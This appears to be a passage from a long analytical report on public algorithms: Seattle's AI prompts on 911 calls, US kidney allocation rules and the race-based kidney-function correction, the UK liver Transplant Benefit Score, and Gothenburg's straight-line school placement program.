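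Sayre also co-authored the Copenhagen trial, and the same design would suit Seattle. The department could hide half the prompts at random and compare patients' waits and outcomes. It would need to record every prompt, including those that dispatchers ignored. Without these records, a patient who was wrongly transferred would struggle to find out whether the software had played a part.

In 2019 a city technology officer in Seattle warned the fire department that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and recommended a plan for informing the public, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that the recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere". European law classes emergency dispatch systems as high-risk. Seattle has an ordinance that requires a review of surveillance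 technology, but the city had not applied it to the prompts.

The city council began asking questions in September 2026. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) quotes one member, Rob Saka, insisting that "humans must be in the loop". Dispatchers already were, so that demand alone would change little. FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reports that officials were considering tracking how long patients wait for ambulances, which is a more useful idea.

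The Seattle Fire Department has since been more open about another Corti product, which transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a trial of the software. Crews tell patients about it and turn it off if a patient objects. The assessment does not cover the prompts on 911 calls. In November, experts called on the city to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation.

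## Kidneys in the United States: exchange programs and the waiting list

People who need a kidney wait for years, so unlike ambulance callers, they have time to challenge the rules. Two systems distribute kidneys in the United States. Exchange programs arrange swaps among patients who have a living donor, using solvers much like those that schedule buses and train crews. A national waiting list uses priority scores to distribute kidneys from people who have died. The largest public disputes have been over the waiting list, although exchange programs also have to decide how much weight to give each transplant.

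### Swapping donors

A woman may be willing to give her husband a kidney but have the wrong blood type. If another couple has the opposite problem, each donor can give to the other's partner. This exchange is called a cycle, and it can also include three or more pairs. Programs usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs because all the operations must happen at once. Otherwise a donor could back out after their own partner had received a kidney. A chain starts with a volunteer who has no partner in need. The volunteer gives to the first pair's patient, that pair's donor gives to the next pair's patient, and so on.

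*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual formula, which resembles the one for Dutch train crews. The weight of each possible cycle or chain is the sum of the weights of its transplants, and the solver looks for the set with the highest total weight. Each pair can take part at most once, because a donor has only one kidney to give, whereas the crew planners had to cover every trip at least once.

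Suppose pairs 1 and 2 can swap, and so can pairs 2, 3 and 4. Call the first swap S and the second T, each equal to 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the solver maximizes 2S + 3T, where S + T ≤ 1 because both swaps use pair 2. It selects T, so patient 1 gets no kidney. Patient 2 receives one either way, so the choice is between patient 1 and patients 3 and 4 together.

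Now suppose that patient 1's immune system would reject most kidneys, and a committee raises the weight of that transplant to 2.5. S scores 3.5 and T still scores 3, so the solver chooses S and one fewer person gets a kidney. Any weight above 2 has this effect. By setting such a weight, the committee decides that a transplant for this patient is worth more than two for others.

Freedman and colleagues write that committees often set such weights in an opaque and ad hoc way. In the national program run by UNOS, a nonprofit, the factors included which hospital had registered the pair and whether the patient had once donated an organ. A 2015 proposal would also have counted how hard the patient was to match and whether their donor had already given a kidney in an exchange that then fell through.

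### Weights from a survey

To see whether the public could supply the weights, Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which characteristics a kidney policy morally should and should not consider. They recruited the participants through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants listed age as something to consider 80 times, behavior such as diet and drug use 53 times, and other health problems 44 times. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total.

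Another 289 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a single kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had taken one drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or a skin cancer in remission. These traits gave eight profiles and 28 pairs. Every respondent judged all 28 pairs, taking seven minutes on average. Respondents chose the otherwise healthy 30-year-old light drinker in 94% of the comparisons that included that profile, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission in 6.4%.

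The researchers turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a respondent prefers patient *i* to patient *j* is

*p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

where *p* is a patient's score. The top profile scored 1 and the same patient with cancer scored 0.236, so the model predicts that 1 / 1.236, or 81%, of respondents would choose the first. The scores reflect how widely people agree on a choice. They do not show that saving the first patient is four times as important. Nor had anyone asked whether one favored patient should outweigh two others. For these reasons the researchers used the scores only to break ties. The solver first finds the largest possible number of transplants and then picks, from the plans that achieve it, the one with the highest total score. In the example above, T would win whatever patient 1's score.

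In 20 simulations of five years each, about 61.7% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, however, pairs with the top profile matched nearly twice as often as pairs with the bottom one. Almost all of this effect occurred among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order made little difference. A committee that uses weights only to break ties therefore needs to debate mainly the order of patients.

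Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights. The respondents may not represent the public, no doctors or patients took part, and a real program would have to account for more than two ages. Demeulemeester and colleagues would settle such ties by lottery, which would give the heavy drinker the same chance as anyone else.

Lay people have made judgments like these before. In the early 1960s a Seattle doctor had only four dialysis machines, which filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and a committee that included a minister, a housewife and a banker chose who would use them. Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book* recounts the backlash against the committee, which had no clear rules and, reports suggested, favored male breadwinners with families.

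### Life-years and age

Robinson's book, *Voices in the Code*, describes a later and more careful attempt to involve the public. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for the national waiting list, and UNOS runs the software under a federal contract. Patients, donors and their relatives must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the network's board. In 2003 the board ordered a review of the kidney rules, which ranked people mainly by time on the list. Sometimes older patients received kidneys that would outlast them, and young patients had to rejoin the list because the kidneys they received soon failed.

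The first major proposal was to maximize life-years from transplant. For each patient, the software would estimate survival with the kidney and subtract estimated survival on dialysis. (Britain later adopted a liver score that also counts life-years, but only over the first five years.) The network presented the idea to hundreds of people at a Dallas hotel in February 2007, according to Robinson in a transcript published in *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023). The network's charts showed that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7% to 23%, while the share for people in their fifties would fall by about half.

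One of the speakers was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that destroys the kidneys over decades. He had looked after himself and run marathons, and he argued that the plan would punish him for not having needed a kidney sooner. Robinson also objects that the plan would have favored people who were wealthier and whiter and had received better care, because healthier patients gain more years from a transplant.

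OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) shows that the network consulted on life-years again in 2008 and held another public forum in January 2009. The change was therefore slower than Robinson suggests in a talk for Data & Society, where he says that the network abandoned the plan after this meeting. The proposal also gives a more practical reason for dropping the plan. A patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, and hospitals could not keep everyone's medical tests up to date.

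The next proposal reserved the most durable fifth of kidneys for the fifth of patients with the longest expected survival, and gave patients within 15 years of the donor's age priority for the rest. According to projections in American Medical News (2011), the share of kidneys going to people aged 50 and over would have fallen from 57% to 46%, although Robinson describes the proposal as preserving everyone's chances. The network dropped the age bands after hearing in August 2011 that they might violate federal law against age discrimination.

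The final version kept the rule for the top fifth of kidneys and allocated the rest mainly by waiting time. The network had run more than 50 simulations while developing it, and OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013) compares the main options.

| Option | Life-years gained per year | Share of transplants to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years, with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
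| Life-years | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age bands, with top fifth reserved | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age bands only | 14,044 | 45% |
| Top fifth reserved, the rest mainly by waiting time | 8,380 | 52% |

Few public bodies publish their trade-off curve so plainly. Using age bands alone is worse on both measures than combining them with the reserved fifth. The other four options form a curve along which each further percentage point requires giving up more life-years. Going from the life-years plan to the combined plan gives up 10,571 life-years for 17 percentage points, or about 620 per point. Going from there to the final plan gives up 6,843 for 6 points, or about 1,140 per point. The network took this last step because of a legal objection, and the table does not show that patients or the public thought it was worthwhile.

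### What the comments changed

The network invited comments on the final version in late 2012. According to OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013), 121 of the 225 responses supported it and 96 opposed it. Of the opponents, 43 worried about older patients and 29 about people with Grawe's disease. The committee in charge replied that people over 50 would still get 52% of transplants, compared with 10% under the most aggressive option. Since people over 50 made up 63% of the waiting list, the committee considered that share "a fair compromise".

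It made some smaller changes, such as limiting a new consent requirement to the least durable kidneys, but left the survival score alone. The score depends on age, diabetes, earlier transplants and years on dialysis. For someone without diabetes or an earlier transplant who has started dialysis, it is

0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

with the first term set to zero for anyone under 25. A low score means a long expected survival. Five years on dialysis add 0.56, as much as 12 years of age.

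The committee stressed that the score has no age cutoff, and that a 50-year-old in good condition could be in the top fifth. But by its own figures, the top fifth included 97% of candidates aged 18 to 25, 10% of those aged 46 to 55, and nobody over 54. For the oldest patients, the formula had much the same effect as a cutoff. The score also predicts survival only roughly. Its concordance is 0.69, meaning that it puts two patients in the right order about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The committee accepted this because the score only sorts patients into two groups, a defense that is reasonable only for patients far from the line between them.

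Within each group, points determine the order. Patients get one point for each year of waiting and four if they have been a living donor. Those whose immune systems would reject practically every kidney get 202. Before they were given this many points, they received 0.09 compatible offers a year, compared with about 17 for patients without this problem. Children have priority over most adults for the better kidneys.

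The old rules counted waiting time from the day a patient joined the list, which favored people whose doctors referred them early. The new rules also credit earlier time on dialysis. This was one of the less contested changes, but it may have mattered most for racial equality. Some commenters objected that it would weaken the incentive to refer patients promptly. The committee kept the credit in full because it found that removing or capping it would disproportionately harm minority patients.

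### What ten years bought

The new system started on December 4, 2014. A separate organization, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, had run the simulations and then tracked the results. Robinson reports that transplant rates for different races moved much closer together. Later studies cited in *United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) Database Analysis* found that the disparity had shrunk but not disappeared. The transplant rates cover only people on the waiting list, and many patients who could benefit from a transplant never get onto it.

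The debate also left out a major source of inequality. Kidneys went first to patients in the donor's local zone, and median waits in some groups of states were more than twice as long as in others. Robinson found hardly any discussion of the zones in thousands of pages of records. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued over the zones, and within days the network had to replace them for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital. It adopted a similar change for kidneys in 2019. Holman's lawsuit quickly brought about a change that a decade of consultation had not attempted, but few people were willing to defend the zones on principle. A court would have found it harder to decide how to weigh life-years against a fair chance for older patients.

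Whether participation was worth the time depends partly on what would have happened without it. If the network's forecast was right, patients lost about 8,380 life-years for every year of delay. But adopting the first proposal quickly would have cut the share of kidneys going to people over 50 by about half, despite strong opposition from patients. Robinson doubts that the participants reached consensus, and describes the result as "earned, mutual acquiescence" among people whom the process had partly worn down. People with time and money could take part more easily, and the network did little to help the others.

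The early hearings seem to have been worth the delay, because they showed the network that a plan popular with doctors was unacceptable to many patients. The time spent in later years is harder to justify. The committee took up age bands in 2009 but did not learn of the legal problem until 2011. A legal opinion at the start might have saved as much as two years, or over 16,000 life-years by the network's projection. The final round of comments took only three months, but it changed little on the question that divided people most.

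### A formula that added function

This debate did not address an error that was keeping Black patients from earning waiting time. Adults who are not on dialysis start to earn it when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 milliliters per minute. Laboratories make the estimate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. From 1999, a widely used equation raised the estimate for Black patients because of small studies and a mistaken theory about racial differences in creatinine.

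Adjusting for race could raise a Black patient's estimated kidney function by as much as 16%, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022). At that rate, a Black patient whose result would otherwise be 18 got 20.9, above the cutoff of 20, and could not start earning waiting time until the unadjusted result fell to about 17.2. A non-Black patient with a result of 18 would already have been earning it.

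*Is the patient Black?* (Durham, 2025) describes a patient named Craig Merritt who noticed the race adjustment on his laboratory reports. His doctors' only explanation was that it was just the calculation. Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, stopped using the adjustment in 2017. In 2020 the Harvard historian of medicine David Jones and his students published a critique of race adjustments across medicine, and several more hospitals then dropped the kidney adjustment. In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organizations recommended a race-free equation, and the transplant network banned race-based equations from July 2022.

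The ban did not restore waiting time that patients had already lost. The network first proposed letting hospitals apply for corrections voluntarily, but the policy it adopted in December 2022 required them to do so. Hospitals had a year to check every Black patient on their lists, find old test results, recalculate them without the adjustment and apply for the missing time. They also had to notify all kidney candidates of every race before and after the review.

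By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received waiting-time credit, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). The median credit was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of these patients had received a kidney. Many would have received one eventually, so the policy mainly brought transplants forward. The study behind these figures found an immediate increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others.

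A commentary published with the study took this as a sign that the correction had not harmed other races. That is probably too strong, because moving some patients up a list moves others down. Transplants were increasing and the delays were spread over a much larger group, so the delays could be real but too small to detect. The credited patients had a good claim to go first in any case, since the old order was based on a false measurement.

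The correction also missed many people. Fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit. Some had never had a test before their kidneys failed, but others may have missed out on credit because their hospitals could not find the records. The network had no data on which equation anyone's doctor had used. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a hospital where 109 of 274 eligible patients received credit. For another 104, the hospital lacked the necessary test results, and nine had died. No database records how many Black patients across the country died because of the adjustment, either on the waiting list or before they could join it.

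Even so, few public bodies have corrected a formula's past results on this scale. The network could do this because the harm was lost waiting time, which it could restore, and because the recalculation needed only an old blood test. Patients did not have to discover the error or prove that it had cost them a transplant. Jazmin Evans, a doctoral student in Philadelphia, learned of the error from a letter in March 2023. The credit brought her waiting time to about eight years, and she had a new kidney by July 4.

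The 2014 rules had their own race adjustment. The index that ranked kidneys by how long they were expected to last lowered a kidney's rating more if the donor was African American than if the donor had diabetes. The committee's summary of the 2012 comments does not list the adjustment among the main objections, and the network did not remove it until October 2024.

### Skipping the list

These rules matter less when organs bypass the list. The local organizations that collect organs are supposed to offer each kidney to patients in order. If hospital after hospital declines, the kidney deteriorates, and staff may offer it out of sequence to a hospital that is likely to accept. Hospitals have reason to be cautious because regulators judge them on how many recipients survive the first year. In comments published in March 2026, the American Society of Nephrology warned that even a small change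 in survival rates can affect a hospital's standing.

Out-of-sequence transplants rose from 342 (2% of transplants from deceased donors) in 2020 to 2,927 (16%) in 2023, according to Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025). A later study, reported in ConsultantLive's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, counted 4,595 (22.6%) in 2024.

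If staff depart from the waiting list to rescue kidneys that nobody wants, they should do so only after many refusals. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, reports that the median position at which they left the list fell from 393 to 28. The share of kidneys that went to waste also rose between 2020 and 2023. It might have risen further if staff had kept to the list, but these figures give little support to the claim that most of the skipping was necessary. Skipped patients have no obvious way to find out, and a 2025 preprint, *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation*, concluded that irregular coding hides some cases even from analysts.

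The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, ordered it to deal with the problem. In its reply, OPTN (2025) promised to audit cases in which staff had given their reason as "other, specify". HRSA also set up a working group and a compliance process.

This has delayed the next allocation system, called continuous distribution, which would replace the current categories with a single score that combines all the factors. Under the categories, a patient just below a cutoff ranks behind everyone above it. The network published the concept in 2021. Its kidney committee worked with MIT analysts, whose software showed how changing the weight of each factor would affect the results. The committee sent the most promising combinations of weights to the Scientific Registry for simulation. In September 2023 the board told the committee to address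 wasted kidneys and out-of-sequence offers as well. Then, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review*, the agency directed the network to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had corrected the out-of-sequence problem.

Congress has tried to make the system less dependent on UNOS, but *UNOS continues to run the deceased-donor organ allocation system* (2026) reports that the contractor still operates the matching software. Greater federal control could make it easier to enforce the order of the list, but it could also weaken the participation that Robinson admired. In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) published a letter from patient groups about the rules on out-of-sequence allocation of lungs, a problem the groups believe has largely resolved itself. They complained that the authorities appeared to have overridden the unanimous advice of the network's lung committee,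 and asked how expert advice and clinical evidence had informed the decision.

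## Livers in the United Kingdom: the Transplant Benefit Score

In March 2018 the United Kingdom began using the Transplant Benefit Score to rank liver patients by how much life a transplant would add. The American kidney network had dropped that goal after years of consultation with patients. The score counts only the next five years of each patient's life. Partly for that reason, it has tended to put older patients ahead of younger ones, whereas the American plan would have favoured the young.

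NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs, runs the scheme itself, so no outside vendor shares the responsibility. The waiting list is fairly short, with 781 patients in March 2025 according to NHS Blood and Transplant.

### Need, utility or benefit

Before 2018, a donated liver went first to the transplant center for the area where the donor died, and doctors there chose the patient. They gave priority to the sickest, using a formula called UKELD that measures the severity of liver disease from a few blood tests.

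In November 2013 a working group began looking for the allocation system that would give the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The group counted survival from the day a patient joined the list. If it had counted only from the day of the operation, passing over the sickest patients could have improved a system's results.

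A patient guide from the charity British Liver Trust explains the three goals that the planners considered: need, utility and benefit. Allocation by need gives livers to the people most likely to die without one. Allocation by utility favors those who would live longest after a transplant, who are often less sick. Benefit is the difference between a patient's expected survival with the liver and without it. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), the scheme's own evaluation, describes how statisticians compared these goals. They built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated allocation with each model alone and with both together, using records of patients they had not used to build the models. The combination gave the best results for waiting-list deaths and years of life.

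### Two forecasts and a subtraction

When a liver becomes available, the program makes two forecasts for each patient on the scored list. They draw on 28 variables, of which *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* counts 21 for the patient and seven for the donor. The score is

*L*₁ − *L*₀

where *L*₁ is the number of years, out of the next five, that the patient would live on average with this liver, and *L*₀ is the number without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Because the donor's details affect *L*₁, the order can change from one liver to the next.

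Each model starts with a survival curve for a standard patient and adjusts it with a parameter for each variable. In a model of this type, a parameter of 0.2 for a medical condition would raise the risk of death at any moment by about 22%, and a parameter of zero would leave it unchanged.

Many livers are allocated without this calculation. Patients who will die very soon without a transplant come first, as do some children and people who need several organs. A random draw then sends about 90% of the remaining livers from brain-dead donors to the scored list. The other 10% go to patients with less common conditions, such as unbearable itching, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time. When a donor was declared dead after their heart stopped, the local center still chooses the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 liver transplants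 from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025. Just over a third of these, about 2,400, followed an offer to a named patient on the scored list. The 2,400 excludes the months when such offers were suspended during the pandemic.

### What five years leaves out

An invented example shows the effect of the five-year limit. The last column is a guess at what the two patients would gain over their whole lives.

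| Patient | Years lived out of next 5, untreated | Years lived out of next 5, with transplant | Score | Lifetime gain in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 60-year-old | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 13 |

The 60-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain almost twice as much life. Better transplant surgery could not change this order. Even if the operation guaranteed the younger patient another fifty years, only five would count, and the 30-year-old's score would be 5 − 3.5 = 1.5.

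Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, trace the problem to the target variable. The scheme was meant to add as much life as possible, but its models predict survival over only five years, because the developers had no data for a longer period. About 85% of transplant patients survive five years, so most groups of patients can expect about 4.5 of the five years with a new liver. Because *L*₁ is nearly the same for everyone, *L*₀ decides the order. In practice, the score mostly measures need, although its designers chose it to balance need against utility.

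That makes the result easier to defend than it looks from the table. Without a transplant, the 60-year-old would probably die first, and if the 30-year-old can wait for another liver, both may live. But new patients keep joining the list, and a young person can be passed over for them repeatedly while getting sicker. Some become too ill for surgery and have to leave the list. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could never score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

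Attia, Webb and colleagues modeled how the score changes with age in a study published the following year in The Lancet Healthy Longevity. Their results suggest that the problem goes beyond younger patients being healthier. They concluded that the predicted benefit for older patients whose disease was too mild to qualify for the list exceeded that of many younger patients with UKELD scores above 60, a level they call highly urgent. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient charities, quotes this conclusion. Sicker patients were therefore scoring below healthier ones because of their age. The study did not measure how many young people died as a result.

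Lengthening the forecast would help younger patients, but doctors already find survival after a transplant hard to predict, and a thirty-year forecast would depend on how today's patients compare with people who had surgery decades ago. A longer forecast could also push older patients so far down the list that they had little chance of a liver. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting more data, or adding a constraint that keeps the ages of recipients close to a mix that society has agreed on, which would require someone to choose the mix.

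### The cancer result

About a fifth of the adults who joined the waiting list in the scheme's first years had hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver. In March 2023 The Lancet published a letter from Attia, Rowe and colleagues about "implausible algorithm output". According to Narayanan and colleagues' account of the criticism, the program predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score. In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

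The likely cause is that the program uses separate models, built from different data, for patients with and without cancer. The cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable by itself, so the fault appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

Other doctors defended the score in The Lancet. According to a reader's summary below Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Raj and colleagues replied that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and that they do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed out that deaths on the waiting list had fallen. Qu and Schmelzle objected to the critics' proposed alternative, an urgency score called MELD, because it has its own problems with cancer patients.

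The older methods do have faults. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* criticizes American rules that rank cancer patients by waiting time and yes-or-no criteria. These rules give the same priority to people with very different prospects, and cancer patients still get transplants sooner than others. The paper proposes ranking everyone by benefit, but with one model for both groups, which would avoid the British mistake.

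Raj and colleagues give a good reason for some cancer patients to wait, but their argument is a weak defense of a system that gave patients with cancer hardly any livers for three years. NHS Blood and Transplant had already updated the models in October 2022, five months before the letter appeared. In April 2025 the seven charities were still asking whether the change had worked.

### Fewer deaths, in some years

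The strongest argument for the scheme is that fewer people die waiting. The simulation predicted this, and Narayanan and colleagues accept, based on later studies, that the scheme saves more lives than the old system did. The agency's long-run figures are less consistent. Before the change, 10% to 11% of adults either died or became too ill to stay on the list within a year of joining it. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Within two years of joining, it was 12% to 14% before the change and 9% to 14% after. The best years were much better than under the old system, but the worst were about the same. The pandemic disrupted part of the period, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

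It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the score. The UK began ranking patients by benefit on the same day in 2018 that it began sharing livers nationally. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing caused much of the improvement, because it got livers to very sick patients in regions that had too few. They also think the score may have helped only because it measures need better than UKELD did. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly, as one would expect if the forecast of life after surgery has little effect on who gets a liver.

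### Sarah Meredith and the web calculator

In 2015, before the scheme began, a patient group told the planners through official channels that a five-year limit would understate what younger people gain, adding that "younger patients have not yet had the chance to live their lives." The limit stayed in place, even after the 2022 update. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have realized how large the effect was. Public information about the scheme focused on the variables that go into the score, which gives little indication of what the models predict or over what period.

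PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced* says that patients on the list were due to receive a letter about the scheme when it started. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, found out about the score by accident, according to a November 2023 Financial Times story summarized by Narayanan and colleagues. Her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of how the score worked. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand. She also learned that her doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal against it.

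Meredith eventually found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. Harrison also co-authored both critical papers in the Lancet journals. Anyone can enter a patient's details into the calculator and see the score. By changing one entry at a time, she could see how much her age counted against her.

In effect, the calculator produces counterfactual explanations on demand. People who cannot follow the statistics can still use it, because they only have to compare two results. Such explanations could not help Meredith raise her score, since she could not make herself older, but they can be strong evidence against a formula. If adding cancer to a patient's record raises the predicted survival, the formula is probably wrong for every patient with cancer.

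The outside website let patients check what officials told them, and an official version could have done so from the first day. Patients could not work out their place in the queue from a score, because their place depends on who else is waiting and on the next donor. The website also could not make anyone answer the questions it raised.

### Appeals about joining and appeals about rank

Britain's liver appeals panel considers only whether a patient can join the transplant list. The National Appeals Panel, set up in 2011, hears cases that fall outside the normal criteria for joining. A patient's doctors submit the case, and each of the seven transplant centers has one vote. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews all 149 appeals from 2011 to 2020. The panel approved 118 of the 139 adults and all ten children.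 Of those approved, 95 adults and nine children received a transplant. The adults it turned down were mainly older patients with cancer.

A patient who wins such an appeal joins the list, but their score may still be too low for them to receive an offer. Meredith's complaint was about rank, which such an appeal does not change. The allocation policy refers to mechanisms for exceptional cases that its guidelines "do not cover", but the guidelines do cover patients with low scores.

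A patient's own doctors can correct only one part of the score, the data. Centers must keep sending current test results so that the program ranks people properly, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) reports on how well they do so. A patient who has become sicker since the last update may have too low a score, and new results can raise it.

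An appeal about a patient's rank would be harder to organize than one about joining the waiting list. A center has 45 minutes to answer an offer, which is far too little time to hear a dispute over a particular liver. A panel would have to give a patient extra points in advance, and those points would count for every later liver and put other patients at a disadvantage.

Doctors have some discretion over livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), calls these livers a lifeline for some patients whom the score disadvantages. According to the allocation policy, these livers have about twice the usual risk of failure, so patients who depend on them may be accepting a greater risk because of their low scores.

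### Monitoring and repairs

A committee has monitored the scheme since it began, with regular statistical reports. These record that an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes on September 11, 2019, also introduced an untested change to the liver program. The change affected how many patients appeared as candidates for a named offer, and the agency removed it eight days later.

In May 2023, after the committee had discussed the matter, the agency set the parameter for being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer. Being in hospital then no longer affected these patients' scores, even though the data had shown a statistically significant link between it and survival. This shows that people can change how much a variable counts when they think its weight is wrong, and they could have reconsidered age in the same way.

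Other repairs took much longer. The draft of the formal review that followed reported that some agreed adjustments had waited more than five years, according to *NLOS*, the response to the draft by the charity PSC Support. The charity wants the new system to have enough computing support for agreed changes to take effect promptly.

### The 2025 review

The agency opened the review to patients in early 2025. In March, British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited people who had received or were waiting for a transplant, and their families, to fill in a survey. The accompanying plain-language guide set out arguments for and against need, utility and benefit. It explained the five-year measure but did not mention that the measure could disadvantage younger patients.

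The seven charities' joint statement, which gathered 103 signatures in a week, asked for independent experts to check the calculation, a review of how it treats age, and some account of patients' quality of life. The score is based only on survival, so it gives no weight to patients' suffering. One patient who waited more than three years was too ill to work by the second year. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly made a plan to end their life if things got any worse.

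Health economists usually count quality of life after a treatment, which can disadvantage disabled people because they appear to gain less. The charities wanted poor quality of life on the waiting list to count as a reason for an earlier transplant. The review's draft took a similar view but acknowledged that nobody had a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose.

The agency presented the draft recommendations at two webinars in September 2025. According to PSC Support, they would replace the benefit score with a simpler one centered on need and stop using age as an unadjusted variable. Patients with certain diagnoses could get standard extra points. The recommendations would also introduce a tool for calculating scores, which the charity wants patients to be able to use, and an appeals process for priority.

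Ranking patients by need instead of benefit may change their order less than it seems, because the current score already measures mostly need. In the example above, the 60-year-old would still come first, with 1.5 expected years against 3.5. Younger patients would gain more from the new handling of age, the extra points and the appeals than from this change. PSC Support accepts a needs-based score only with such adjustments. It also wants centers to keep their discretion over the other livers until the new system has been shown not to unfairly disadvantage any group.

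NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that in November 2025 statisticians were examining what effect the recommendations would have. In the December and January issue of *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote both critical papers, and Mumford heads the agency's transplant statistics. The policy they have to replace, last revised in October 2025, still bases liver offers on transplant benefit.

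## Gothenburg: school places assigned by straight-line distance

In 2020, Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, used a new program to assign about 12,000 school places. The program measured distance in a straight line, so several hundred children ended up at schools across the river that divides the city. Sarah Meredith could test the British liver score on an outside website, but parents in Gothenburg had no such tool. One parent, Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg, sued the city and lost for lack of proof.

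### Four neighbors, four schools

In November and December 2019, families in Gothenburg listed up to five schools in the city's second citywide school choice. The first had been held the year before, and the city said in a press release, *Nu öppnar skolvalet inför hösten 2020* (Göteborgs Stad, 2019), that it had learned a lot and made changes so that the second would run smoothly. Administrators had previously placed pupils by hand, using spreadsheets. Kronblad writes in her chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book from the European think tank FEPS, that the city did not tell families it was now using a program.

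The city posted the results online at 4 p.m. on April 30, 2020. Kronblad's son and his classmates had places at eight different schools, and four children from one block had places at four different schools. About a hundred children from Majorna, a central district, were to go to school in Lindholmen, which is close on a map but across the river. The journey took a tram, a bus and a boat.

Preliminary figures in Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020) show that 78% of pupils got their first choice, down from 88% the year before. The share who got none of their choices rose from 4% to 13%. The city warned that the two years were hard to compare, because families could list only three schools in the earlier one. But listing more schools should have made it easier to get one of them, so the comparison probably understates the decline.

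### What the law required

Sweden's Education Act requires a municipality to place children where their parents want, unless this would override another child's legitimate claim to a school close to home or cause the municipality significant organizational or financial difficulties. Sjögren, Carlbaum and Adolfsson (2026), in *Municipalities’ Different Interpretations of Justice for Families Who Do Not Participate*, note that each of Sweden's 290 municipalities interprets "close to home" for itself. Gothenburg promised a school within about 2 kilometers for the youngest pupils, 4 for grades 4 to 6, and 8 for grades 7 to 9, measured along walking or cycling routes. According to Kronblad, case law also requires a municipality that ranks children by distance to measure it along those routes.

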